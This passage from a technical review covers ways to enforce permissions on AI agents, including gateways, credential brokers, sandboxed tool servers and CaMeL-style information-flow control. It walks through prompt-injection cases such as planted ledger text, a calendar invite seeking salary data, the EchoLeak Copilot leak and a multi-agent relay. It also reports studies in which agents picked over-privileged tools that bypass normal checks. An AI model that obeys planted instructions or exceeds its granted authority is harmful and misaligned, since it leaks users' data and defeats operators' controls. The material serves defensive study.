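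Open frameworks can also gain controls without changing, if developers run them on managed runtimes. AgentCore accepts any framework, and Google's managed runtime accepts several. In June, Microsoft (2026) said it expected its hosted agents to become generally available by early July, with isolated sessions and a choice of frameworks. Managed runtimes may bring controls to more developers than a new standard would, because developers can keep their existing code.

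Suppose a merchant moves a LangGraph refund agent from its own server to AgentCore. The agent gets an identity, and AgentCore can check the user's login before the agent starts. But if the refund tool is an ordinary function inside the agent's program, it will still call the card processor directly, bypassing the gateway's $500 rule. To enforce the rule, the merchant has to move the tool behind the gateway and attach a policy.

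Absorption therefore protects the deployment without changing the framework. If the merchant later moves the agent back to its own server, it could take the rules written in Cedar, but the identity service, the credential store and the gateway would stay with AWS. Someone counting protected LangGraph agents would say that the controls had spread to an open framework, but sceptics would say that they had never left the platform, which is what matters to a user who can't use it.

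Several kinds of user are in that position:

- **Offline users**, such as a ship or a factory with an isolated network, can't depend on a gateway in a distant data centre. They may lose the model as well, since Google Cloud doesn't let customers serve Gemini on Cloud Run or GKE.
- **Sovereign users**, such as a government department that must keep its data and systems under national control, may not be able to use a foreign provider. A local data centre helps with where the data is stored, but a foreign company may still run the service.
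- **Local users** want an agent to work on their own computers. An OpenClaw user who asks it to sort family photos would have to upload the photos, or give a remote service access to the computer, to get a hosted runtime's protection.
- **Cost-limited users**, such as students and small charities, may not be able to pay for hosting and logs. Paying to self-host can be difficult too. A reply on LangChain's user forum, in *Best practices for self-hosting LangGraph Server OSS without LangGraph keys*, says that only enterprise customers can get the keys for a self-hosted deployment, although the LangGraph library itself is free.

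These users face different dangers. A student's agent might damage one laptop, while an agent in an isolated factory could control machinery. Absorption could leave out some deployments where a wrong action would do the most harm, even as the number of protected agents rose quickly.

### What concentration costs

Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, or 85.5%. Sohail measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of each network's squared share. The index would be 1 if one network carried everything, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. The index was 0.736, almost all of it from Cloudflare's share.

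This figure overstates concentration among all MCP servers, because Sohail tried five times as many Smithery servers as others. If Cloudflare carried all 56 of the reachable Smithery servers, as their shared domain suggests, it carried 9 of the other 20, which is still a large share. The figure also describes the network that answered the request, which may have been relaying traffic to a machine elsewhere. An outage at Cloudflare could make such a server unreachable even if the machine behind it was working normally. An agent halfway through a booking might then charge the card but be unable to confirm the seat.

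A security flaw at a shared host can do more damage than an outage. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found a flaw in Smithery's hosting system that gave them access to more than 3,000 applications, most of them customers' MCP servers. An attacker could have run code on those servers and collected the keys that users sent to them. A login on each server would not have stopped this, because the attacker would already have been inside the hosting system. Many of the keys were long-lived, so the attacker could have kept using them after Smithery fixed the flaw.

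Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of receiving the report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Concentration helped here, because one fix protected every hosted server. If 3,000 operators had run the flawed software separately, an attacker would have had to find and attack each copy, but some operators might have taken months to install the fix.

Platform logins also make outside inspection harder. Sohail wanted to scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions aimed at agents, but 63 of the 76 servers required credentials to list their tools. The scanner found nothing suspicious on the seven open servers, and the rest remain unexamined. A company choosing a tool server would have to sign up before it could check the tool descriptions its agents would read.

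Sohail suggests a public, signed log of each server's tool descriptions, modelled on the logs of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The platform could keep its login, and customers could check the tools a server offered them against the log to detect any difference from what it had published. The log would also give users the record of changes that the MCP registry lacks.

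## The case for enforcing permissions outside the agent framework

Supporters of enforcing permissions outside the framework argue that it can work for organisations that can't move their agents to a cloud platform, even if LangGraph's maintainers never make authorisation checks mandatory. An agent acts through credentials, tools and network connections, so an organisation that controls all three can limit the agent without trusting or changing its framework. The main difficulty is that a component outside the framework often lacks information about what the user asked for and what the agent has just read.

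### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, the network company that carried most of the servers in Sohail's study, published a detailed design of this kind in August 2026. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive data it has already accessed. Each run counts as a new agent, so a nightly job gets new permissions every night.

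An identity broker issues a credential for each task. The credential names the agent, the task and the person or organisation behind it, and expires by the time the task ends. It works only with a secret key that stays in the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it. Published OAuth standards already cover both features. But the standard that ties a credential to a key protects only the address and type of a request, not its contents. The harness therefore has to send exactly the request it checked, or someone could change a payment amount after the check.

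A permission ceiling limits what a task can do. Someone writes a template for each kind of task, such as one that lets a reconciliation job read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system grants only the permissions in the template that the user and the agent service also hold, then applies the data owners' rules. The agent can't raise this ceiling while it works. Templates suit repeated jobs, because one template covers every run, but are less useful for requests nobody foresaw.

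The harness checks each tool call and its inputs, while the network layer checks each outbound connection, including those from programs the agent starts. Both refuse anything the task's policy doesn't explicitly allow. A bug in one should leave the other working, but both rely on the same record of the task's permissions and must refuse requests if that record is unavailable.

The most unusual control is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when an agent reads protected data. The organisation decides in advance which data are protected and which permissions the agent loses, usually those that would let it send data out. The harness withholds the data from the model until every enforcement point confirms that it has switched to the reduced permissions. Nobody can restore the lost permissions during the task, even by clicking "approve". MCP's step-up flow, by contrast, only adds scopes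 as the agent works.

The enforcement points also write a log, which doesn't depend on the model's account of its own behaviour. The organisation can use the log to improve its templates, for example by removing a permission that many runs never used. Silverlock calls for a person to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

### A nightly reconciliation

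Silverlock's main example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a settlement report from the company's payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor if it finds certain exceptions.

When the scheduler starts the task, the system sets a ten-minute permission ceiling covering five operations: fetching the report, reading each of the two ledgers, opening a support case and posting the summary. The agent has no general ability to send messages or open web addresses.

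The agent then fetches the report. Company policy classes the report as protected, so the harness holds it back while the Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. The harness stops any unfinished work that relied on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report to the agent, which then reads the ledgers.

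One ledger entry contains a planted message that the reconciliation is complete and that the agent should attach the full account history to a support case for audit purposes. The agent tries to open the case. The original ceiling allowed this, but the reduced permissions don't, so the harness blocks it. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network blocks that too. The log records both attempts.

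To post its summary, the agent must submit the result to a trusted program that accepts only a status and numerical totals. The program stores the result and returns an identifier, which the agent must supply to post the summary. The summary has no free-text field, so the agent can't paste the account history into it.

The attack fails even though the model followed the attacker's instructions, but the same rule would block some legitimate work. The agent would normally find an exception only after comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it would have lost access to the support desk. A genuine support case would need a new task, which would also start with reduced permissions unless an authorised person had lowered the data's classification. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will deny harmless actions, especially before an organisation has refined them.

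The design also can't ensure the summary is true. Planted text might lead the agent to report that the accounts match when they don't. Data could still leak to an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through any route the checks don't cover.

Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could host these controls, and the article recommends using a platform of that kind. Other suppliers could still build much of the design because the credentials rely on open standards, although the Trust Ratchet has no standard yet. The article describes no customer deployment and gives no measurements.

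The design also still depends partly on the framework. In an ordinary LangGraph program, the framework carries out the tool calls, which makes it part of the harness. Malicious code in that program could then use the key meant to protect the credential. An organisation that doesn't want to trust LangGraph has to move the key and the tools into a separate program.

Shared agents remain a problem. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same agent in a team channel. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and Bob then asks about it. A full answer would leak the figures, but limiting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't claim to have solved this, and suggests either keeping each person's work separate or accepting the narrower permissions.

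### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's design relies more on judging each action. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) combines fixed rules with an AI system that takes into account who is asking, what they normally work on and how sensitive the data are. The system can allow an action, deny it or require a further check, such as a security key touch or a manager's approval.

In the Beyond Zero example, a salesperson who handles financial-services accounts in the Northeast uses SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports. The agent tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older security model would allow the request because the agent and the salesperson both have valid identities and access to sales reports. Beyond Zero's policy also requires a relevant work assignment for documents this sensitive. The salesperson has none, so they must confirm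 that they intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If they fail these checks and a slower analysis of their recent activity finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off their access, usually without human review.

This approach could catch suspicious use of a permission that an agent legitimately holds. Cloudflare's design would allow such use until the agent triggered one of the events listed in its policy. But an AI system can misjudge an unusual request, and an operator can't list in advance everything the system will block. Google's slower investigations take minutes, which may be fast enough to interrupt a large download but not to stop a single payment. The system also needs detailed, current records of people's jobs and projects, which many companies don't have.

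*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal prototypes and deployments improved Google's detection of access abuse. The paper gives no figures for attacks caught or legitimate requests blocked, so it's hard to tell how well the AI judgement works. Silverlock considers the two designs compatible, since a smaller set of permissions leaves the AI system fewer actions to judge.

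### A broker in 160 lines of code

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose audit found no default confinement in three frameworks, also built a broker in about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and their tools. If the orchestrator in the flight example asks another agent to compare fares, the broker issues that agent a new token that permits only searching, works only with that agent's identity and expires soon. The broker signs the token with a secret, so if the agent deletes a restriction, the signature no longer matches.

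Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks four things:

- The signature is valid.
- Nobody has revoked the token or the one it came from.
- The caller is the agent that the token names.
- The token's restrictions allow the call.

The broker blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against the researchers' stand-in for common practice. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

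A further test used 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial system with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who took over a sub-agent with a shared, all-purpose credential could perform all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The size of this gap comes largely from the set-up. The shared credential permitted everything, so the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions, and with 81,000 actions the gap would have been about ten times as large. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers assigned. The test shows that the code enforces the limits it receives, and that a compromised sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with the size of the company's systems. It doesn't show that real tasks need only one or two actions, or that anyone could write limits that tight for them.

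The test also used no live model, and the researchers haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. Each action simply paired a tool with a resource. A real deployment would have to translate calls containing amounts, addresses and free text into terms the broker could check, and a mistake in that translation could let a harmful call through. The researchers haven't released the code, so others can't repeat the test or look for flaws in it.

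As the researchers expected, one further attack succeeded, in which the thief presented the victim's identity as well as the stolen token. The broker therefore depends on a reliable service for issuing identities, such as SPIFFE.

The 2.6-microsecond figure is for a simple check on one machine. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a fuller check, which considers the task's scope and where a call's inputs came from, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds to a task. That is tolerable for a nightly reconciliation but annoying for someone waiting for a reply. Running the full check only on risky calls would save time, but an attacker could try to make a dangerous call look routine.

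### A calendar invitation with planted text

Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical attack to show how a check's result depends on where it is placed. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside email address. The assistant reads the invitation, tries to fetch the salary from the personnel system, and tries to send the email.

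A well-placed check would deny both actions, because the task's permissions cover only reading one week of the calendar and the requests came from text that an outsider wrote. The check doesn't have to detect that the text is malicious. The user can later confirm each denial or approve the action once.

The table shows what each of the review's six positions can use and what it lacks in this case.

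| Position of the check | Information it has | What it lacks or can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and inputs | The link to the invitation, unless another component supplies it; calls that take another route |
| In the software that runs the agent's steps | The user's request, earlier steps and, if the software tracks it, where text came from | Calls that bypass this software |
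| In a wrapper around the email tool | The recipient's address | Whether the user asked for the email |
| In a gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | The task behind the email |
| In a sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The purpose of an email sent through a permitted service |
| In the email service itself | The account and the operation, whichever route the call took | Often, everything except who holds the credential |

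Only the software that runs the agent's steps has the information needed to show why this email is wrong, and an attacker may be able to bypass that software. A gateway at the email service lacks that information, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through.

This matters less when the task is narrow. If the gateway receives a credential that allows only reading the calendar, it can refuse both actions without knowing about the invitation. But if the user had asked the assistant to reply to the invitations, the assistant would need to email people outside the company. The gateway could still block the salary lookup, but it could no longer easily tell a reply from a leak. Outside enforcement therefore works best when a task needs few permissions. It is weaker when an attacker can use the same permissions as the user, which matters most in high-risk deployments.

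### Confining tool servers on the user's computer

A network gateway offers little protection against a tool server on the user's own computer, because the server can delete files without sending anything over the network. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines these servers with permissions modelled on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest, a file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges, and the user approves particular folders and web addresses. The server's code doesn't have to change.

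For example, an agent that documents a software project might use one server to read the code and another to look up web pages. An attacker could plant text instructing the agent to erase every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website. AgentBound would prevent the erasure by giving the file server read-only access to the code folder, and the leak by letting the web server contact only the approved documentation site.

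Writing manifests for thousands of servers would take a lot of work, so the researchers had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They then asked the developers of 96 servers for feedback, and 74% did not respond. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on few replies, with about 17 developers accepting the manifest and four rejecting it.

The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the automatically generated manifests matched exactly for 28 of them. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the automatic ones. Such omissions would stop legitimate tools from working, which is safer than granting too many permissions but would tempt users to turn the protection off.

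In 14 public test cases, AgentBound could stop eight attacks, missed five, and could stop only part of the remaining case, which combined several attacks. One attack it stopped came from a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address. It missed a poisoned clock tool whose description included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. AgentBound didn't block the transfer because it used an approved service.

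The containers added roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds to a server's start-up time on a Mac and up to about 400 on Linux. After that, common operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. AgentBound downloads the server's package before it applies the network restrictions, so a malicious installation script might be able to send out data before they take effect.

### Permission for one month or one flight

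An agent that needs to check one month of a calendar often gets access to the whole calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an open-source system for granting narrower access. Each permission combines an action with a resource, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function written for that application uses the call's inputs to determine which permissions the call needs. AC4A then compares these with the permissions the user has granted.

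In a flight-booking demonstration, the user lets the agent read the calendar for June. AC4A blocks the agent from reading July, and from adding an event on 29 June because its access is read-only. The user then lets the agent search for flights, but it can't book flight DL 1847 until the user grants permission to book it. AC4A also blocks the agent when it tries to read the user's credit card details.

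AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser. It hides restricted parts of a page before the agent sees them, so an agent with permission only to read the calendar can't see the button that saves an event. This partly addresses the problem with AWS's desktop agents, which is that a gateway can't determine what their clicks and keystrokes will do. But any part of a page that nobody has mapped to a permission, such as a forgotten button, stays visible and available to the agent.

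Sharma and Grossman consider the mappings AC4A's biggest practical limitation. Someone has to write them for each application and update them when the application changes. The two researchers made one for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also can't yet easily express a rule such as "allow purchases below 200 dollars". Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a given day could later delete another event on that day.

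AC4A has a mode, called YOLO, in which a language model grants whatever permissions the agent needs. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log. The demonstrations show that AC4A can enforce detailed permissions, but they don't measure how often the mappings are wrong or how many requests a user would have to answer each day.

### Building the controls around a LangGraph agent

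Suppose a merchant runs a LangGraph refund agent on its own servers. The main agent reads customers' complaints and passes approved cases to a sub-agent that issues refunds. Open-source software exists for each part of the protection, but nobody appears to have tested the parts together. Silverlock advises starting with a single agent, which would show the merchant how much work the rest will take.

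The merchant should first remove the agent's standing credentials, because an agent that holds the card processor's key can bypass every later check. Kagenti, an open-source platform from IBM Research and Red Hat, runs agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. According to Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), Kagenti automatically places two helper programs beside each agent. One obtains and renews the agent's SPIFFE identity. The other registers the agent with Keycloak, an open-source login service, so that it can get short-lived tokens. The Kagenti project describes these helpers as "transparent to agent code", which supports the claim that the framework can stay as it is. This setup mostly adds labour, since someone has to run Kubernetes, Keycloak and the identity service.

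Some card processors accept only a fixed key. For these, Infisical offers Agent Vault, an open-source proxy that it announced as a research preview. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* explains that the proxy keeps the key on its own machine and adds it to each outgoing request. The agent can't reveal the key, but it can still use it. If planted text leads the agent to request a refund, the proxy will attach the key unless a rule forbids the request. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an early internet draft, separates the decision to allow access from the delivery of the credential, so that a policy check can come first.

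Next, the merchant isolates the agent's process in a container, using Docker for example, and gives each local tool server its own container, as AgentBound does. This adds a fraction of a second at start-up, and someone has to decide which files each container may use. Isolation fails if the merchant shares too large a folder or an attacker finds a flaw in Docker or the Linux kernel. It also can't separate tools that run inside the agent's own program, so the merchant has to change its own code, though not the framework, to move the refund function to a separate tool server, as on AgentCore.

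The third job is to force all traffic through a gateway. Firewall rules should let the agent's container connect only to the gateway, which decides whether to pass each request on. agentgateway (2026), an open-source project, describes a gateway that enforces policy and adds the real credential to each outgoing request. It presents this as an enterprise feature, so the merchant should check how much of it the free version includes. The gateway adds a step to every call, and the agent can't work if the gateway is down. The protection fails if any direct route to the card processor stays open. If the gateway can't decrypt a request, it can check the destination but not the refund amount.

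The gateway then needs rules about the inputs to each call. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that sends each tool call to a separate server for a decision. It has an adapter for LangChain, and Luo and colleagues say that adding it takes about ten lines of code. Its rules can use the call's inputs and the session history, so the merchant should be able to limit refunds to $500 and block a second refund to the same customer. Writing and testing those rules will take much longer. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of the attacks the software stops or the delay it adds. The part that intercepts calls runs inside the agent's program, where malicious code could bypass it, so the merchant should repeat the most important limits at the gateway.

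AC4A would suit a different kind of rule, such as letting the agent read only the order a customer is complaining about. The merchant would have to write the function that links each call to an order.

The main agent and the refund sub-agent also need different permissions. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines SPIFFE identities with token exchange, so that each request carries information about the user. It limits each request to the permissions the parties share. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses OpenFGA, an open-source permission engine, to record who delegated what to whom. The method adds these records to a company's existing access rules without rewriting those rules. It can set conditions such as a time limit, or let an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

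The merchant has to model these relationships and record each handover, which is a lot of work for two agents but may be worthwhile for twenty. The separation fails if both agents run in one LangGraph program and share an identity. Kagenti gives an identity to each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, so the refund sub-agent needs its own pod.

The gateway and the other enforcement points can send their logs through OpenTelemetry, the shared format for monitoring data. Each record should identify the task, user, agent, action and decision. The merchant has to pay for storage and decide who may read records that contain customers' details. The log will miss any action that bypasses the enforcement points. An attacker who can edit the log could hide a fraudulent refund, so the merchant should keep it in storage that the agent can't alter.

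The last step is to test whether cancelling a task stops it. Surapani and colleagues propose a test that needs only a short script and a system such as Keycloak to revoke access. A user authorises an agent for an hour and cancels after 45 minutes, and the agent tries to act again at minute 50. That attempt should fail, and the agent's actions before the cancellation should have worked. The merchant should also cancel while a refund is in progress, and then try again with a saved copy of the token.

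Self-hosted credentials can stay valid after a task is cancelled, as AgentCore's can. Slides from PyTorch Conference Europe (2026) describe a set-up that renews agents' identity credentials only about every 60 minutes. If the refund at minute 50 goes through, the merchant can issue tokens that last only a few minutes, or make the gateway check on every call whether the task has been cancelled.

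## The case that high-risk deployments need more than permission checks

The merchant could build all these controls and still have an agent that refunds the wrong people. Each refund could stay below $500, go to a different customer and reach the gateway with a valid token. The argument for stronger controls in high-risk work starts from cases like this, where a person approves a goal, such as clearing the complaints queue, and the agent works out which actions to take. Each action passes its permission check even though nobody has approved the series as a whole.

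*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) argues that an organisation should authorise effects instead of tools, because an agent chooses its own actions. The organisation would set which data the agent may read, who may receive that data, what the agent may change and how much it may spend. A scope such as "email.send" sets none of these limits.

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Every agent obeys its limits, but together they buy two. A shared record could prevent this by reserving the item before either agent pays, but retries are harder to handle. If a purchase times out, the agent may try another shop or split the order, so the new attempt no longer looks like a repeat of the old one.

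### EchoLeak

The best-known example comes from a managed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw that Ravia's team at Aim Labs found in Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material, follow the instructions and leak sensitive information to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything.

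Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Copilot had permission to read both the email and the internal files, and combining them was its job. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, adds that the attack also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions and its restrictions on outgoing links. Permission limits can still be useful, since a tighter limit on outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak. But the flaw shows that read permissions do little to protect a file once an agent reads it alongside a stranger's text.

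### Turning a sentence into a limit

Surapani and colleagues explain that a computer can enforce a goal such as "Summarize and send the report" only after someone has specified the permitted operations, documents, recipients and time window, and how far the agent may delegate. One research system, PAuth, derives such limits from the wording of the task. But the wording may be ambiguous, and a manipulated request may produce wider limits than the user intended.

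A limit can be recorded correctly and still not reach the service that has to apply it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice, and the written policy records that limit. The system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail but doesn't specify the message or the recipient. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver any message the agent sent, to any recipient.

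Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is then everything those controls allow to happen, and α translates those events into the policy's own terms. If ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits, the system must satisfy:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The system must allow only what the policy permits, so allowing mail to Bob breaks this rule. A system that blocks mail to Bob and also some legitimate mail to Alice still follows the rule, but it prevents some useful work.

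Checking the formula requires an accurate description of what each tool can do, which Zhou and Zhang call an effect contract. The description can go out of date unnoticed, for example if a translation tool starts sending documents to an outside company but keeps the same name and inputs. The formula also takes P as given, so checking it can't show that the user meant something else.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with a model that has five parts: the original grant, the plan, delegation, the flow of data, and a record of what has already happened. They found good designs for each part but no system that covered all five. The model comes with proofs, but they haven't measured it in use.

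### What an agent can piece together

An agent could infer a planned merger from records it is allowed to read. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases. A database might refuse to reveal one person's salary but answer questions about groups. Someone could ask for the total pay of a ten-person team, then the total without its manager, and subtract to find the manager's salary.

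Database designers responded by auditing series of queries and adding small random errors to the answers. Surapani and colleagues say that neither method transfers directly to agents, which draw on many changing sources and combine them in ordinary language. The review lists possible remedies, such as labels that travel with data, limits on the number of queries, and human approval before a sensitive conclusion leaves the system, but treats none as settled.

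People use agents largely because agents combine information well, so a rule that prevented every sensitive inference would also prevent much of their useful work. Controlling who receives an agent's conclusions is probably more practical than stopping the agent from drawing them. Information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, takes roughly this approach.

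### CaMeL and its successors

The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program to fetch the notes, summarise them and send the result to the colleague. A separate model with no tools reads the notes and writes the summary.

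An attacker who plants text in the notes can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program also tracks the source of each piece of data and checks a policy before every tool call, so it can block a call that would send private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that someone has labelled the data correctly, and that the model can plan the job before reading the material. The last assumption fails for many ordinary requests. For example, an agent asked to deal with whatever is in the inbox can't plan the job until it has read the emails.

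*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. One of those defences, Progent, checks each tool call against a permission policy that a language model derives from the task. KAIROS is also the name of the researchers' own system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
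| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL let through about one attack in total, compared with about 72 for Progent, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. These results used GPT-4.1, from 2025. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B, CaMeL still completed only 40.4% of ordinary tasks. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which probably made the strictest systems look less useful than they would be in an office.

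Hempel and colleagues rank the systems by the share of tasks completed multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. On that measure, CaMeL scores 37.9, below the 43.8 of an agent with no defence. This ranking makes little sense for high-risk work, where one successful attack may do more harm than a hundred unfinished tasks.

Other evaluations found a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SPA* (2026) tested a different agent that plans before it acts. Turning on information-flow control reduced successful attacks from four in 949 attempts to none, but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks usually stopped a task because it used untrusted data as an input to a protected tool. Many legitimate tasks have to do this, such as paying the amount shown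 on an emailed bill.

A successor called TACIT drops CaMeL's split between planning and execution. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), TACIT blocked every attack but one and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In that one, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. This counted as a successful attack on the benchmark, though it would have done little harm.

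CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a database agent, a main agent and a messaging agent each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the main agent treated the instruction as data. The main agent then included it in its message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data to the outsider.

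The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a wider test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knew about the weakness in the separate setup could still target it. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models, so better models may make this kind of control more practical.

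### Waiting to see what an action does

KAIROS gets its better completion rate by postponing decisions. The agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, where its file changes go to a temporary copy and its outgoing requests pass through a monitor. The monitor allows actions that clearly follow from trusted sources and refuses those the operator has forbidden. It holds many of the uncertain ones while the agent carries on as if they had gone through. A language model or a person then decides on them after seeing what the agent did next.

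Suppose an agent setting up a software project installs a small script that an online guide recommended. This is normal, so a monitor that had to decide immediately would have little reason to block it. If the monitor can delay its decision, and the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor can discard the script before it becomes part of the project. A strict version of KAIROS that refused every uncertain action completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, about half as many as the full version.

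The results were weaker in harder tests. When an attacker could rewrite each attack over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. KAIROS completed 37.1% of open-ended tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. The tests used simulated tools, so they measured the decisions, not the virtual machine's protection.

The method works only for actions that can wait. If the agent needs an answer from an outside service before it can continue, the monitor has to decide at once. The model that reviews held actions also reads the attacker's text, which could mislead it.

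### When the evidence for trusting an agent lapses

None of these controls checks whether the agent deserved its permissions in the first place. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes linking permissions to the evidence that justified them, and removing them when that evidence no longer applies. Cloudflare's design, by contrast, removes permissions when an agent reads protected data.

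Shajari's main example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If prices become far more volatile, those results are weak evidence of how the agent will behave, even though its model and credentials haven't changed. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order, or let it only make recommendations. Evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to current conditions. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, but never above a ceiling its owner has set.

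The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41, and the order then waits in a queue. Meanwhile the market changes, the trading limit falls, and version 42 takes effect. Before the order reaches the broker, a final check compares the version numbers and rejects it. An ordinary credential might still be valid then, because nobody had revoked it or edited the policy.

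Someone has to list which evidence supports which permissions, and the system has to detect changes in conditions quickly. The final check must happen where the trade takes effect. Shajari tested the design only for trading, using scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can reduce authority as designed, but not that the evidence it relies on can be used to predict when an agent will do harm.

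### Choosing the less powerful route

An agent can also need less authority if it picks a different plan. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent could write a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. A system that grants exactly the permissions the second plan needs still exposes data unnecessarily, because the first plan would also have produced the report.

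Zhou and Zhang would have the agent choose a plan π from Π_q(g), the set of plans that achieve goal g to quality q. The plan must also satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the authority it needs, A(π), is within what the user has granted, G. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for more authority or suggest a more modest result. This assumes that the system can judge a plan's quality and the authority it needs before carrying it out.

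Models don't reliably make this choice unaided. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, a finding that Parkinson and colleagues cite in their paper on elastic least privilege. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools went through the personnel system's normal checks, while the powerful ones bypassed them, for example by writing directly to the database.

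The ordinary tools first returned temporary errors, and Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The finding therefore mostly concerns how agents react to failure. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 tasks, but that choice was its first move in only 5 of them. Three models, including GPT-5.2, had an overall rate of over-privileged choices below 10%.

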